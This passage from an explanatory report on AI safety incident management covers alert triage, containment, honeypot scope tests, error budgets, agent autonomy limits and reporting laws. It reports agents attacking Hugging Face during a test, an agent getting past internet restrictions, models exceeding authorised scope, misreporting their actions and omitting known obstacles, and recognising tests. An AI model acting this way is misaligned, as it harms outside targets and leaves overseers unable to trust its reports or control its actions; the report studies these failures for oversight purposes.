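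Last, the team checks the configuration by comparing the time of the rise with its dated list of changes to prompts, filters, tools and servers. If a new filter version went live on two of ten server pools on Monday and failures rose only there, the filter is the most likely cause. The team should also check the measurement settings, because an accidental change to the sampling rule can look like a regression.

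If the harm is severe, the team shouldn't wait for all of these checks. If the alert is real, two hours of checking would allow about 1,250 extra harmful replies. Restoring last week's filter may take minutes and is easy to undo, so the team could do that first and confirm the alert afterwards. A full rollback disrupts far more people, so it needs better evidence.

Some alerts concern a single event rather than a rate. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, the logs of that event are enough to confirm it.

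Severity depends on the kind of harm, how many people it reaches, whether it is still happening and whether anyone can reverse it. In *The CASE Framework*, a proposal for governing companies' AI agents, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose three tiers for ordinary incidents: automatic recovery, investigation by an AI system, and escalation to a person. They want the most severe alerts to skip these tiers and page the responsible executive directly, because bad news sounds less serious as it moves up a hierarchy.

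### Containing the harm

The table compares six ways to contain a regression. Apart from the GPT-4o figure, the speeds are rough estimates.

| Measure | Speed | Side effects | What it won't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter | Minutes to hours | More wrongful refusals | Harms that the filter can't recognise |
| System-prompt change | Minutes to hours | Can alter unrelated behaviour | Strong habits from training |
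| Reduced tool access | Minutes, if software outside the model enforces it | Agents can't finish some legitimate tasks | Harmful text |
| Partial withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Some users lose a feature or a version | Faults in the rest of the product |
| Full rollback | About a day for GPT-4o | All users lose the new version's improvements | Faults that the old version shares |
| Halted training | Hours | Delays later models, including safer ones | Harm from models already released |

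The fastest mitigations tend to be crude, so a team may use one for a few hours while it prepares a better one. The team can also limit a mitigation to the riskiest users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk, without extra refusals for everyone else.

For agents, a check outside the model can prevent many failures without retraining. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results with and without Auto-review, a safeguard that can deny an agent's actions. On an internal safety benchmark for computer use, Auto-review cut the failure rate of the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 22.0% to 4.3%. Astra's rate fell only from 2.4% to 1.8%.

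OpenAI also runs classifiers that automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity by Astra. It acknowledges that its safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a user may have to review an action before the task continues, while for API customers the task stops.

Halting training can protect outsiders from agents that act during training or testing, though it does nothing for current users. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks while it improved network isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place.

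Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause days after Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Two leading developers in a similar position therefore made opposite decisions. An agreed limit on incidents or failure rates would have made it easier to judge which was right.

OpenAI paused training again in September. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, an agent had got past the company's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. OpenAI also introduced monitoring software meant to flag unusual agent behaviour within 15 minutes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had resumed training by mid-November, after cutting off the models' internet access.

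### Turning an incident into a test

Before a rollback, the team should save the faulty version, its configuration and its logs. Otherwise the rollback may stop the harm but leave the team unable to reproduce the failure. Engineers can then undo recent changes one at a time on a copy of the faulty version until the failure disappears. Any test added for the failure should fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one, because a test that passes on both hasn't reproduced the fault.

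OpenAI built such a test after the Hugging Face attack. It gives a model a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task and measures whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. The system card calls the outside target a honeypot, a decoy left as a temptation. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the permitted target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI has thus turned a single event into an indicator, expressed as a rate, that it can measure again on every new model. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published in October for GPT-6.1 Terra, also includes the honeypot test.

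The 48% comes from a deliberately hard test, so it isn't the rate for ordinary tasks. The strength of the 0% result also depends on the number of attempts, since no failures in 300 attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

A bigger concern is training to the test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI both strengthened its alignment training and built the evaluation, so Astra may have learned to avoid this particular kind of temptation. That would be worthwhile, but the result would then be weaker evidence about how Astra handles other kinds. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, described earlier, Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the instructions didn't specify whether internet use was allowed. The tests differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's result comes from training to its test, but it does show that a 0% rate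 on one scope test doesn't hold in all situations.

A developer can reduce the risk by keeping some versions of the test away from everyone who works on training and asking outsiders to write others. The versions should differ in substance. For example, one version could give the model an accounting task that it can't finish without opening a colleague's private files. If the model passes the original test but fails this one, it has probably learned about honeypots in cybersecurity tests but not much about permission in general.

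### Agreeing in advance what stops

A written error-budget policy settles the main questions before an incident, because during one the people who want to keep a product running will usually have good arguments. For the policy to work, Google says, the people responsible for meeting the objective also need to agree that it is achievable, and the organisation needs to commit to using the budget in its decisions. Otherwise, Google warns, the objective will be reported but won't guide decisions.

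Google's published example policy freezes releases when the budget is exhausted, except for urgent fixes and security fixes. It also requires a written review of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. If people disagree about the calculation or the response, the chief technology officer decides.

A release freeze is a weaker remedy for harmful replies than for outages, because the model producing them stays online. A safety policy therefore also has to cover the version already in use.

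If the chatbot from the start of this section has an objective of no more than 10 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, its budget for four weeks is 280,000 failures. At a rate of 25 per 100,000, it produces 25,000 failures a day and uses up the budget in about 11 days. A policy could freeze all launches that might affect the indicator when half of the budget is gone, on the sixth day, and require a stricter filter when three quarters is gone, on the ninth. When nothing remains, the team would have to return to the last version that met the objective or withdraw the feature. Safety fixes would be exempt from the freeze, and the stop rule for severe failures would apply throughout.

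The policy also has to name who may override it. Google wants each objective to have an owner with the authority to trade new features against reliability. In a small company this might be the chief technology officer, and in a larger one it is normally the product manager. A product manager is a questionable choice for a harm objective, because product managers are usually judged on growth and the people harmed have no say. It seems better to require a written reason, an expiry date and agreement from someone outside the product team. An exception that ends after seven days unless both the owner and the outside approver renew it is much less likely to become permanent.

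### Shrinking an agent's autonomy as the budget runs down

A freeze has only two settings, but a company can give an agent more or less freedom in small steps. In August 2026, Telukunta and colleagues proposed tying that freedom to the error budget. They calculate the budget from the number of decisions the agent makes. Invented actions, breaches of scope or policy, and cost overruns all use up the budget, along with ordinary technical failures. The agent's autonomy at time $t$ is then a function of what remains:

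$$a(t) = g\left(B_{\text{remaining}}(t)\right)$$

The only condition on $g$ is that the agent never gains autonomy as the remaining budget shrinks. While plenty of the budget remains, the company may let the agent do more by itself. As the budget runs down, people make more of the decisions, and once it is gone, the company stops giving the agent more autonomy. Telukunta and colleagues leave the exact steps to the operator.

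For example, an agent that makes 200,000 decisions in four weeks with an objective of 99.95% has a budget of 100 failures. It might work freely until it has failed 50 times, then need approval to delete files or contact anyone outside the company. After 80 failures, it might lose the ability to change anything.

If 5% of the agent's decisions involve deletions or outside contacts and so need approval, people would have to review about 360 a day, which would take 12 hours at two minutes each. Telukunta and colleagues argue in the same paper that human oversight fails when agents produce more varied behaviour than people can absorb, even with software. The rule would add to the reviewers' work just when the agent is making the most mistakes, so the company needs spare reviewers before adopting it.

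The budget could also recover without the agent becoming any safer. Once people must approve every risky action, they will catch many of the agent's errors, and the measured failure rate will fall. The agent then regains its freedom, and the failures return. An operator could avoid this by also counting the bad actions that reviewers reject. The operator should weight failures by severity too, because the formula treats a cost overrun and a serious breach of scope alike.

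No published test shows that the rule reduces harm. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run the mechanisms behind their principles in large companies, but the three empirical studies they describe classify past agent failures, compare 22 software tools and score 35 public deployments. A useful trial would randomly assign similar agents to fixed or budget-based permissions and compare harm, completed work and hours of human review.

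### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's test results. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for how it reports its work to users.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it didn't accurately disclose its actions. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. GPT-6 Astra, presumably the predecessor, had scored 0% on the honeypot test less than four weeks before, but that good result didn't guarantee one for the next version.

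According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the new model had become less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard. This improvement may be connected to the regression, because an agent that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle has more opportunities to get around a restriction. OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

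This is good evidence that alignment results can stop a commercially important release at OpenAI, but not that OpenAI uses a numeric objective. The reports give no failure rates and don't state the standard for release, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed a fixed threshold or managers weighed the results and decided against releasing it.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a blog post that quotes the new system card, reports mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. They were also easier to jailbreak, and OpenAI adjusted their refusal boundaries in response. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good scores harder to trust.

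Omitting known obstacles is close to one of the two problems that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", which is presumably the same failure. GPT-6.2 may be much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and only slightly worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted a regression it would have rejected in September. A published limit would have let readers tell which explanation is right.

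### Legal duties to monitor and report

Some incidents must also be reported to the authorities. The main laws in the European Union, California and New York set deadlines for these reports, but none sets a maximum failure rate.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life. Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Telukunta and colleagues give the start date as August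 2026, which was correct until an amendment came into force in July.

A general chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system. The Act has separate rules for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | In force |
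|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious incidents | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The duty to report dates from August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
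| New York's RAISE Act, frontier models | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Individual events trigger these duties, regardless of how much of the error budget has been used. One death may require a report within ten days even if the product has used only 1% of its budget, while a tenfold rise in insulting replies could exhaust the budget without requiring any report. California's law is narrower and concentrates on catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A suicide after bad advice from a chatbot would usually fall outside it.

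The AI Act comes closest to requiring a numeric objective. Providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. They set these thresholds themselves, but must do so before the test. The code of practice similarly asks developers to define their own criteria for accepting risk.

The Act also requires a provider investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Saving a complete copy of the faulty version before changing anything makes it much easier to contain the harm quickly and still comply.

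California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count has no denominator or limit. A rise could mean that more users were in distress, that the chatbot had become better at recognising distress, or that more people were using it.
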